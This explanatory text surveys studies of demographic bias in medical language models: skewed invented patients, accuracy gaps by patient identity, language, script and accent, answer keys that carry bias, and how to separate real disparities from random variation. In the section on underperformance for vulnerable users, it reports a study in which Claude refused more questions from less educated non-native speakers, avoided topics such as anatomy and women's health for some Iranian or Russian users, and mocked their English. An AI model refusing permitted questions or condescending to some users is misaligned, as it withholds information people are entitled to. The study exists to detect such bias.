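*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) gives a real example close to erasure. It compared the summaries that Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma wrote of social care records. Llama 3's summaries showed no measurable difference between men and women. Gemma's mentioned physical and mental health more often for men and described men's problems more bluntly, using phrases like "he is disabled" for men and "requires assistance" for women.

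Gemma also used more negative language about men, so a test that measured only tone would have found that it favoured women. But a care worker who reads a softer description of a woman may decide that she needs less help.

### Eighteen diseases and 36,000 invented patients

When a model invents a patient, there is no record to compare the text with, so the question becomes which people the model depicts. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write cases of 18 conditions, including high blood pressure, HIV, lupus and colon cancer. Both are reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. They date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

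The researchers worded the request in ten ways, always specifying a US population, and ran each wording 100 times. That gave 1,000 cases per condition from each model, or 36,000 in total. For each group they then calculated:

$$\text{misrepresentation} = \text{share of the model's cases} - \text{share of real US patients}$$

If 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the misrepresentation would be +20 percentage points. Docking and colleagues called a gap significant when it exceeded 20 points in either direction. They chose this threshold as large enough to matter in practice, and report that thresholds of 10 and 30 points supported the same findings. Statistical tests alone would have been less informative, because with 1,000 cases even a small gap can be statistically significant. By the 20-point standard, both models' racial mix differed from the real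 one in all 18 conditions.

These are the medians across the 18 conditions, in percentage points, with the lowest and highest values in brackets:

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Female | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

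For o3-mini, at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions, and gender was off by that much in 10. For DeepSeek-R1, the counts were 16 and 12. For GPT-4, both counts were 12 in the earlier study whose method Docking and colleagues followed, so the reasoning models showed no clear improvement. The comparison is loose because they took GPT-4's results from that study and did not rerun the model with their own prompts.

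The wide ranges show that how much both models over-represented Black patients varied by disease. They did so most in diseases strongly associated with Black patients, such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. Both models also exaggerated the share of whichever sex is more common among real patients.

Docking and colleagues also read the intermediate reasoning behind 20 randomly chosen DeepSeek-R1 cases. The reasoning text described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group, then gave the patient that identity without citing any figures. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and suggest that spelling out such associations may strengthen them, though 20 examples from one model cannot establish this.

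### A typical patient or a fair sample?

Docking and colleagues raise a possible, more innocent explanation for the results. A model asked for one case may return a typical patient, whereas the researchers wanted a random sample of all patients. Suppose 60% of people with a disease are women. A teacher who needs one typical patient could reasonably choose a woman. If a model makes the same reasonable choice in 1,000 separate conversations, all 1,000 patients are women and the misrepresentation is +40 percentage points.

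This explanation fits the gender results well but the race results less well, because a disease can be more prevalent among Black people while most of the people who have it are White. Suppose a town has 8,000 White and 1,000 Black residents, and 10% of the White residents and 20% of the Black residents have high blood pressure. The town then has 800 White patients and 200 Black ones. The wording in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning suggests that the model may have confused a group's *rate* of disease with its *share* of the patients.

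If the model is only producing typical cases, the problem may be easy to fix. A teacher could request a whole set of patients at once and specify the mix, or could show the model the cases it has already written, as Docking and colleagues propose. But students who learn from an uncorrected set see the same skewed patients whatever the cause.

### Three baselines, three verdicts

Docking and colleagues compared the models' cases with real patients. They could instead have used the whole population or equal shares for every group, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose 65% of the people with a disease are Black, in a country where Black people make up 13% of the population, and a model makes 40% of its patients Black. The model underrepresents Black people compared with real patients, but overrepresents them compared with the whole population or with equal shares for four racial groups,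 which would be 25% each.

| Baseline | Expected Black share | Gap | Verdict with a 20-point line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 65% | −25 | Under-represented |
| Whole population | 13% | +27 | Over-represented |
| Equal shares | 25% | +15 | Neither |

The right baseline depends on what the cases are for. Students learning how likely a disease is in a given patient need a set of cases that resembles real patients. A course on talking to patients could mirror the population its hospital serves. Equal shares make sense for a lesson on rashes, since a student who has seen a rash only on pale skin may not recognise it on dark skin. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) makes a similar point about erasure, that a group's representation should persist "independent of statistical presence".

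Figures for real patients can also mislead, because they usually count only people whom doctors have diagnosed. If doctors overlook a disease in women, the figures will include too few women, and a model could match the figures perfectly by repeating the doctors' mistake.

Sometimes the figures don't exist. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, whose work on referrals by Chinese models came up earlier, also had those models invent patients. They could not check the hepatitis B cases by income or insurance because China has no nationally representative estimates. Where they could check, the models tended to produce too many patients who were male, Han Chinese, well educated and well paid. Ernie made 79.2% of its patients with high blood pressure male, compared with 42.4% nationally. This pattern looks more like erasure than like the disease stereotypes in the American cases, because mostly advantaged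 groups crowd out the others. (The models also produced too many uninsured patients, which does not fit.)

The choice of baseline matters least when all the baselines agree. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025) reports that GPT-4 made 90% of its heart failure patients male. That result is skewed by any of the three baselines, because men are about half of heart failure patients, about half of the population, and half under an equal split.

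### Which child is at higher risk?

A researcher can also ask a model about groups directly. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots 78 questions about childhood obesity, three times each, and collected 1,638 answers. They used the public websites, as a parent would, and wrote only in English. The chatbots included GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking.

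Most of the questions compared two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect. For example, one child was White and the other Black, and both slept less than nine hours a night. The prompt stated that all other conditions were equal and asked which child was at higher risk of obesity. The researchers asked such questions on six topics: general risk, diet, physical activity, sleep, mental health and genetics. They took the majority answer from the three runs. This table gives the number of topics, out of six, on which each chatbot chose the child named in the column when both children had a risk factor:

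| Chatbot | Black, not White | Hispanic, not White | Low-income, not high-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6 | 6 |

In the United States, obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children than among White children, and more common among poor children than rich ones, so the chatbots' answers have some basis in fact. But the prompt made everything else equal. If the racial gap comes from differences in income, food and safe places to play, it should mostly disappear once those are the same. A chatbot that still picks the Black child is treating race itself as the cause and wrongly applying a population-level difference to an individual child.

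The income answers are easier to defend, because a low income can directly limit what a family can buy. Wang and colleagues still worry that the chatbots treat poverty as a trait of the child rather than a sign of the child's living conditions. The wording may also have encouraged the chatbots to pick one child, since "which child" suggests that one must be at higher risk. ChatGPT rated the Black and White children equal on all six topics, which could reflect sound reasoning or a tendency to avoid the subject of race.

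The study also included questions about a child with no stated group, and two doctors graded the answers. None of the answers contained overtly stigmatising language, so a hospital that screened only for offensive wording would have passed all seven chatbots, despite the pattern in the table.

The doctors also gave credit when an answer mentioned, without prompting, that obesity risk varies by sex, race, income or place. Grok mentioned this most often, in 22% of its answers, and ChatGPT never did. The two parts of the study are in some tension, because a chatbot gets credit for mentioning that Black children have higher rates of obesity but looks biased if it then picks the Black child.

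An answer could avoid the conflict by explaining why the rates differ, but few did. Even Qwen, the best on this measure, mentioned causes such as food access or housing in only 39% of its answers. Four of the seven chatbots, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and GLM, never adapted their advice to families who do not eat a Western diet. That omission comes close to erasure, though the result might have been different in Chinese.

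### Does the bias come from the training notes?

A model might copy a biased association from its training text, or the association might arise in some other way. Soetan (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*. ClinicalBERT, released in 2019, is an older and much smaller kind of model than today's chatbots, and it predicts a missing word in a sentence rather than holding conversations. Researchers can obtain its training notes, which come from one American hospital and date from 2001 to 2012, so Soetan could compare the model's predictions with them.

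Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, such as one about a patient who "became ___ when attempts were made to reposition them", and inserted one of eight combinations of race and sex into each. Soetan then measured the model's probabilities for certain words and compared them with those for a White man.

When the patient was Black, the model gave lower probabilities to "requested", "agreed" and "declined". Soetan interprets this as a denial of agency, since all three words describe a patient who makes decisions. In the notes, "requested" was more common for Black patients, at 8.46 uses per 10,000 words compared with 4.49 for White patients. Of 32 statistically significant differences in the model's predictions, 21 were in the opposite direction to those in the notes, including 12 of the 15 that concerned Black patients. Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises within the model, so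 balancing the training data would probably not remove it.

There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion:

- **The counts look very small.** Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76, which is what one use in 2,100 words would give. The rates for Hispanic patients fit a sample of about 2,400 words. One more or one fewer use of a word could reverse a comparison.
- **The reporting is inconsistent.** The results tables list only 17 of the 32 significant differences. The main frequency table has "compliance" as more common in Black patients' notes, but the appendix has it as more common in White patients' notes.
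- **The comparison is coarse.** Soetan compared predictions for particular sentences with how often each word appeared overall, and combined men and women when counting words in the notes.
- **A difference from the notes is not always harmful.** "Refused" appeared about twice as often for Black patients as for White patients in the notes, and it is a word that can blame. The model gave it a *lower* probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan calls such reversals "bias amplification", but the model has not exaggerated the pattern in the notes.

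The evidence that ClinicalBERT's predictions change with a patient's race in otherwise identical sentences is stronger than the evidence for where the change comes from. Neither the finding nor the explanation necessarily holds for modern chatbots.

### Harm in the text and harm in the reader

All of these studies look for harm in a model's output. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that researchers should also look at how the output affects people's thoughts and feelings. In their example, an algorithm labels a man a credit risk but still approves his loan. He loses no money, but he may come to think less of himself. A clinical equivalent would be a woman who reads an AI-written letter that blames her weight for her knee pain. She gets her referral to a surgeon, but she feels ashamed and puts off her next appointment.

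Chien and Danks list stress, a narrower sense of one's own options, conflict between groups and reluctance to seek help among the possible harms. They also argue that a negative association in a text is not always wrong, because an accurate account of a group's disadvantages might help a government reduce them.

Measuring these effects takes much more work than counting words. Researchers first have to decide, with psychologists and members of the affected groups, which effects to look for. They then have to ask people to fill in a tested questionnaire, on self-esteem for instance, before and after using the system. Some effects might take years to appear. Chien and Danks acknowledge many practical problems. Constant surveys would annoy users, and the people who answered might differ from those who didn't. A chatbot often has no information about which group a user belongs to, and asking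 raises privacy concerns. It is also hard to trace a change in someone's self-esteem to one conversation. They expect researchers will often have to use behaviour as an indirect sign of what people think.

One objection to the broader definition is that it makes harm harder to establish. If harm required proof that a text had changed readers' minds, a hospital could keep using a model that calls patients drug-seekers until someone showed that readers had come to think less of those patients. Corvi and colleagues avoid this problem by separating what a text does from the effects that follow. A reviewer can judge that a sentence demeans a patient, and researchers can study its effect on readers separately. But Corvi and colleagues also hold that such a sentence strengthens an unfair social hierarchy as soon as the model produces it, which makes the harm easy to establish only because they have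 defined it that way.

Correcting a portrayal can also disadvantage the people it favored. Chien and Danks discuss a model that portrays computer scientists only as White or Asian men. Adding women might make some men less likely to imagine themselves in the job, but Chien and Danks argue that men were never entitled to that advantage. This argument is harder to apply in medicine. If a leaflet on heart attacks replaced most of its male examples with women, some men might take their own risk less seriously, and they are entitled to an accurate warning.

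Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors who read stigmatising notes treated the patient less aggressively than doctors who read neutral ones. There is much less evidence about how invented cases affect readers, and Docking and colleagues call for research on whether skewed cases affect clinical decisions. Researchers could test this by teaching one group of students with a skewed set of cases and another with a representative set, then having both groups diagnose the same patients.

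## What is a performance disparity, and how does it differ from unequal treatment?

A model can describe every group politely and recommend the same amount of care for each, yet make more mistakes for some patients than for others. Such a performance disparity can affect how accurate, complete, readable or reliable the output is. For accuracy, the calculation is:

$$\text{accuracy gap} = \frac{\text{correct answers for A}}{\text{all answers for A}} - \frac{\text{correct answers for B}}{\text{all answers for B}}$$

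Accuracy is the easiest of these qualities to measure, but an accurate answer can still be poor. The chatbot that left the maximum dose out of its Vietnamese reply may have got everything else right. A reply can also use terms that only a doctor would know, or a chatbot may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

Unequal treatment means that patients with the same need get different answers. Researchers detect it by comparing the answers with each other, and detect an accuracy gap by comparing the answers with the correct one. If a model recommends one antibiotic to men and an equally good one to women, it treats them unequally but serves both equally well.

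A disparity can affect the model's users or the patients they describe. Researchers look for disparities between patients by changing how a case describes the patient, and for disparities between users by changing how the user writes or what information the model receives about the user.

### The same amount of urgent care, with twice the mistakes

Suppose a triage model assesses 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Spanish speakers, and 300 people in each group need urgent care. The model makes 100 mistakes with the English speakers and 200 with the Spanish speakers. In each group, the model overestimates urgency in half of its mistakes and underestimates it in the other half.

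Among the English speakers, the model misses 50 urgent patients and sends 50 others in their place, so 300 people go to urgent care. Among the Spanish speakers it misses 100 and sends 100 others, which also makes 300. The selection-rate gap is zero. The table adds two more versions of the Spanish results, in which all 200 mistakes run in one direction:

| Group and direction of errors | Accuracy | Sent to urgent care | Urgent patients who get it |
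|---|---|---|---|
| English, evenly split | 90% | 300 | 250 of 300 (83%) |
| Spanish, evenly split | 80% | 300 | 200 of 300 (67%) |
| Spanish, all not urgent enough | 80% | 100 | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Spanish, all too urgent | 80% | 500 | 300 of 300 (100%) |

If errors are split evenly between missed urgent cases and false alarms, Spanish speakers get as much urgent care as English speakers, but more of it goes to patients who don't need it, and 50 more patients with an urgent illness have to wait. A hospital that only counted admissions to urgent care would find nothing wrong. The equal-opportunity gap, which is measured only among patients who need urgent care, would be 17 percentage points.

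If all 200 errors are under-triage, only 100 Spanish speakers reach urgent care, and the group as a whole gets less urgent care than it needs because the model performs poorly. Accuracy is 80% in all three Spanish rows, so it cannot show whether these patients get too little urgent care or too much.

### Worse answers about some patients

FairMedQA is a set of exam questions for testing whether a model's accuracy depends on the patient's race, sex or income. In *AMQA* (the dataset's original name), Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 801 questions from the US medical licensing exam whose correct answers should not depend on these traits. They removed the patient's identity from each question, then had language models write six versions, in which the patient was Black, white, female, male, low-income or high-income. This gave 4,806 questions with known answers.

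In the current version of the study, twelve models were 3 to 19 percentage points more accurate for the privileged groups (white, male or high-income patients) than for other groups. In the first version, which covered five models, the gap between white and Black patients was 14.9 points for GPT-4.1 and 29.1 points for Qwen-Max.

Identity alone probably accounts for only part of these gaps, because the researchers designed the questions to provoke mistakes. They tested each version on GPT-4o mini and, if the version did not trigger a biased answer, had another model rewrite it up to twice. The versions also give each patient a background story. In one question, a man with bladder cancer develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy, and the model has to work out which drug he took and how it works. The white patient was treated at a nationally recognised cancer centre, while the Black patient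 went to a community clinic and had insurance that ruled out certain standard treatments. A doctor might reasonably be less sure that the Black patient had received the usual drug.

An older test that changed only the patient's race or sex found much smaller gaps. For GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the gaps were 0.5 to 4.2 points, compared with 14 to 20 points on the new questions. Real medical records also contain background stories, so the larger gaps still matter, but they do not measure the effect of race or sex alone.

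Some studies count changed answers instead of wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 exam questions, first with no added description of the patient and then with each of six combinations of race and sex. The answer changed in 20.3% of the 5,400 comparisons. Some of those changes may be random variation. Like the flip rates in triage, the figure also does not show whether any group got worse answers.

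### Worse answers for some users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B give worse answers to certain people. They placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. On the science questions, GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Country of origin mattered less among highly educated users. Claude did worse for Iranians in this group, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between users from the United States, Iran and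 China.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users. Among the subjects it avoided with some users from Iran or Russia were anatomy, drugs and women's health. The model answered the same questions for other people, so it did not lack the knowledge. (Whether reliable information is itself a resource, which would make these refusals an unfair allocation as well, is a separate question.)

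These were general-knowledge questions rather than requests for medical advice, and newer models have replaced all three that were tested. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their invented biographies are caricatures. Few patients start by telling a chatbot about their schooling, but the way they write may give similar clues.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how writing style affects models' medical advice. They took patients' questions from a set of invented cancer cases and a medical forum on Reddit, and altered them in nine ways without changing the medical facts, such as adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or making the tone hesitant or colourful. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, answered the questions, and the researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, visit a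 clinic or have further tests. For most of the cases, they used doctors' answers as the correct ones.

All nine changes made the models more likely to keep a patient at home who needed medical care. The increase ranged from 1.8 percentage points for typos to 5.9 for colourful language, beyond the errors that appeared when the researchers reran the original messages. Overall accuracy did not change, so other mistakes must have become rarer. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that more patients were wrongly staying at home.

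The study shows that writing style affects medical advice, but it is weaker evidence about particular groups. The researchers used typos and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little computer experience, whose real messages may look different. Also, a language model wrote the hesitant and colourful versions.

### Languages and alphabets

Differences in accuracy between languages are easier to link to real users. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate on questions with fixed answers in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more digital text. All the other models had larger gaps, up to 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Three models with medical training had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

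The size of the gap depends on the language as well as the model. On average across the 14 models, accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu. A clinic that uses a leading commercial model with Spanish speakers may therefore see only a small gap, while a South African hospital that runs an open model on its own computers to keep patients' data private could have a serious problem. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) also found large gaps for Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu in nearly all the models it tested.

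The free-text answers that ten of the models wrote were also less readable. In Zulu, 64% of the answers had problems with medical terms, 53% had major problems with fluency, and 31% were in the wrong language or mixed two languages. However, GPT-5.4 scored 4.35 out of 5 in the three lower-resource languages and 4.31 in the others.

A low score may also come from a badly translated question. *HealMed* compared the models' accuracy before and after two medical experts checked and corrected every machine translation. In Zulu, the corrections changed accuracy by an average of 5.8 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. A gap of that size in a test with unchecked translations might be weak evidence about the model.

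*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by using 180 cases written in French and translated into English. Two doctors scored five models' answers for diagnosis and reasoning, with a maximum of 18 points. OpenAI's o3 did equally well in both languages, while the other four scored 0.37 to 0.91 points lower in French.

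For GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1, the final diagnosis did not differ significantly, but the French answers less often included the other illnesses a doctor should consider. This would be a gap in completeness that a test of diagnoses alone would miss. The evidence for it is weak because the two doctors who marked that part of the answers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

People who speak the same language may also write it in different alphabets. Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters on their phones. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied 3,153 messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to an Indian health charity in English, five Indian languages and Nepali. More than 80% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. Human annotators labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or having too little information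 to tell, and the researchers compared the models' labels with the annotators' labels.

The models generally did worse on messages in Latin letters, by as much as 24 points in Nepali on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. The table gives the average results for the four best models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o:

| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Latin letters |
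|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Too little information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Too little information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Most of the extra mistakes with Latin letters were on messages that were not emergencies. The models dismissed real emergencies as non-emergencies more often when the message was in the native script. So people who wrote in Latin letters got less accurate triage overall but were less likely to suffer the most dangerous error. They were more likely to have an emergency labelled as too vague, which might delay care by a few minutes if a nurse quickly asks for details, or by much longer if nobody replies.

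This disparity may be fairly easy to reduce. When GPT-4o converted messages from Latin letters into the native script before triaging them, its triage score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above the 78.5 it scored on messages already in that script.

Errors can run in different directions. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) reports that 51.5% of the scenarios labelled medium urgency in English moved up to high after translation. English speakers can also get less accurate results than others. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a model rated psychiatric symptoms from transcripts of open-ended interviews and underestimated severity by 10.4 points on a standard scale for English transcripts, 6.9 for Korean and 4.8 for Spanish.

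### Speech and accents

An AI note-taking system usually works in two stages. Speech recognition transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that mistakes in the first stage compound in the second.

Researchers usually measure the first stage by its word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

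The word error rate gives every word the same weight. If a patient says "I can't take penicillin" and the transcript has "can", the error adds only 0.05 percentage points to the rate for a 2,000-word consultation. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added steady background noise to recordings of medical conversations. The word error rate rose by only 0.71 points, but the rate of unsafe outputs nearly doubled.

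Speech recognition is likely to produce worse transcripts for some speakers than for others. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025) tested eight systems on 162 recordings in Kannada, Hindi and Indian English from an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital. They found that performance differed systematically by gender and between patients and clinicians. Some systems did well on Indian English but failed when speakers mixed languages. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which commercial systems made nearly twice as many errors for African American speakers as for white speakers, and a study of clinical interviews in which error rates were higher for people born outside Germany. According to *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026), noise and distance from the microphone are a particular problem for people with accents and for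 multilingual speakers.

Patients with unfamiliar accents therefore probably get worse notes, but how much worse is much less clear. Jiang and colleagues varied the noise but not the speaker, and their results show that word errors are a poor guide to safety. In a more direct test, people with different accents would act out the same consultation, and doctors would check the finished notes for wrong doses and missing symptoms.

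### The need for an answer key

A difference between two answers does not show which one is worse. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same 38-year-old patient, who had two weeks of headaches with blurred vision and morning nausea, to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model rated the case about equally severe in every language, but recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English runs and none of the Hindi ones.

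Wong had no correct answers to compare the advice against. If the patient should go to the emergency room, the advice was right 30% of the time in English and never in Hindi. If an ordinary appointment is enough, it was right 70% of the time in English and always in Hindi. The same results could mean that accuracy was 30 points higher in English or 30 points higher in Hindi.

Wong suggests that the model infers the patient's country from the language and bases its advice on that country's customs. Adding that the patient was in the United States raised the emergency-room rate to 73% in Hindi and 97% in Chinese, but only to 40% in English. This inference may explain much of the original difference, but the advice still varied with language even with the location fixed.

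The children's triage study by Aljohani and colleagues has a similar limit. When an added line said that the family spoke English, Qwen2.5-7B lowered the child's urgency in 14.2% of cases and raised it in 4.8%. When the line said that the family needed an interpreter, the model lowered the urgency in 8.8% of cases and raised it in 17.1%. The study compared these ratings with the model's own earlier ones, so it shows unequal treatment but not which children got the wrong priority.

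Many real decisions, unlike exam questions, have no single agreed answer. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students judged 800 cases, with three students reading each one. Their agreement on whether a patient needed a clinic visit, further tests or only care at home was between 0.2 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the answer chosen by two of the three readers is treated as correct, a model that gives the third reader's answer is marked wrong, even when that reader had good reasons for it.

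An answer key can also contain the unfairness that researchers hope to detect. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies that found differences in emergency triage by sex, race, language and insurance, and the ratings they used to train their own model came from nurses. Suppose 100 English speakers and 100 Spanish speakers all needed urgent care, but nurses rated only 90 of the English speakers and 60 of the Spanish speakers as urgent. A hospital uses those ratings to mark two models:

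| Model | Measured accuracy, English | Measured accuracy, Spanish | Urgent Spanish speakers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the nurses exactly | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| Rates every patient correctly | 90% | 60% | 0 |

The model that repeats the nurses' mistakes appears perfect and fair, while the one that makes no mistakes appears to have a 30-point disparity against Spanish speakers. A hospital that trusted these scores would reject the error-free model.

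A better answer key might come from several clinicians who rate the old cases again without knowing who the patients were. It could also draw on the patients' later outcomes, though earlier treatment will have affected these. Hiding a patient's race from the clinicians is fairly simple, but hiding the patient's language means translating the record, which may introduce errors.

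## How can a real group difference be told from random variation?

Suppose a model recommends a scan for a man but not for a woman with the same symptoms. The difference may be due to the patient's sex or to random variation, since the model might answer differently if asked about the same man twice.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, then usually picks one at random, favoring more likely words. One run may therefore produce "admit" where another produces "discharge". A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word.

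Answers can vary even then. Companies process many users' requests together, and the grouping affects the order in which a computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total. That is enough to change the answer when "admit" and "discharge" are almost equally likely. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which hardware and the grouping of requests alone changed a model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. A company may also update a model without changing its name.

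### Asking the same question ten times

The instability floor is the share of cases in which a model's answer changes when a researcher reruns the same prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it with FairMedAgent, their software for testing agents, which are models that take a series of actions rather than answering once. The agent rates a patient's urgency, orders tests, reads the results, decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes, and arranges follow-up, so a chance difference in an early step can affect later ones.

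The researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each on Claude Haiku 4.5, keeping every word of the patient's description the same. They recorded six yes-or-no actions per case and compared every run with every other. If seven runs admit a patient and three do not, for instance, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree. Over all cases and actions, 374 of 4,320 pairs disagreed, which is a floor of 8.7%. It varied widely by action:

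| Action | Instability floor |
|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution about controlled drugs | 17.9% |

The model received no criteria for when to advise caution about controlled drugs, so the highest figure may partly reflect a vague question. With only 16 cases, the rates for single actions are imprecise, and the margins of error for four of the six include zero. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action, so all the variation between runs came from the other 21.

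Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini. Those two models are almost the same size, so a hospital could not have guessed their floors from their specifications.

A flip rate means little until someone compares it with this floor. The 20.3% of exam answers that changed in the test by Purkayastha and colleagues would be striking in a model with a floor of 2.5% and unremarkable in one with a floor of 23.7%. In a small pilot of FairMedAgent, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 actions. Repeating the original description changed 5 of 24. (The researchers had reworded one prompt partway through the pilot, so its figures are only an illustration.)

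A model's totals can stay stable across runs even if its answers for individual patients change often. Omar and colleagues re-ran 100 of their emergency cases five times and found no significant difference between repetitions, but a model could recommend a scan for 60 of 100 patients every time and still choose a different set of 60.

The floor also depends on a model's settings. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave the same answers every time, and the floor for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini, fell to 2.7%. gpt-oss-20b, which ran on a company's servers, still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer from five runs reduced Claude Haiku's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. A hospital therefore needs to know the floor for the settings it will use.

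FairMedAgent's design includes a band of acceptable actions for each case, because neither the floor nor the flip rate shows whether an answer was medically wrong. The band for an injury might contain both ibuprofen and a weak opioid. A model that gave a man the opioid and a woman the ibuprofen would then stay within the band, but giving the woman nothing would fall outside it.

The bands are still drafts. The researchers derived them from published guidelines and have not used them in any of their results. One geriatrician has reviewed four of the bands, two of them outside her specialty. Even with finished bands, the planned measure would count only flips between two acceptable actions, so it would miss the more serious case of the woman who got nothing.

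### Flips and net shifts

Imagine 100 pairs of patients, each a man and a woman with the same illness. A model gives the two members of a pair different answers about a scan in 20 pairs. Here are two ways that could happen:

| | Both get a scan | Only the man | Only the woman | Neither | Men scanned | Women scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Uneven split | 40 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 55 | 45 |

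The flip rate is 20% in both rows, but only the uneven split suggests that the model puts a group at a disadvantage. It leaves women ten percentage points behind, while the even split produces no net shift.

Chance can produce uneven splits too. If each of the 20 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. Such a split is fair evidence of a real difference if it comes from a single comparison. But a researcher who made 20 separate comparisons would have a better-than-even chance of seeing at least one by luck, so researchers require stronger evidence from each comparison when they make many.

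An even split does not prove that a model is fair, because opposite differences can cancel out. Women might get ten fewer scans for chest pain and ten more for headaches.

The flip rate is especially bad at revealing small biases. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a model recommends a scan for the two versions of a patient. Each version has its own floor, $f = 2p(1-p)$, and Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

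$$\text{expected flip rate} = \frac{f_A + f_B}{2} + (p_A - p_B)^2$$

Suppose the probability is 60% for the man and 50% for the woman. Their floors are 48% and 50%, which average 49%. The squared difference adds 0.10 × 0.10, or one percentage point, so the expected flip rate is 50%. The ten-point disadvantage therefore raises the flip rate by only one percentage point, an increase few studies could detect.

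A flip rate can fall below the floor even when there is a real effect. If the probability is 60% for the man and 80% for the woman, the expected flip rate is 44%, less than the man's floor of 48%. Researchers who measured the floor only for him might wrongly conclude that sex made no difference.

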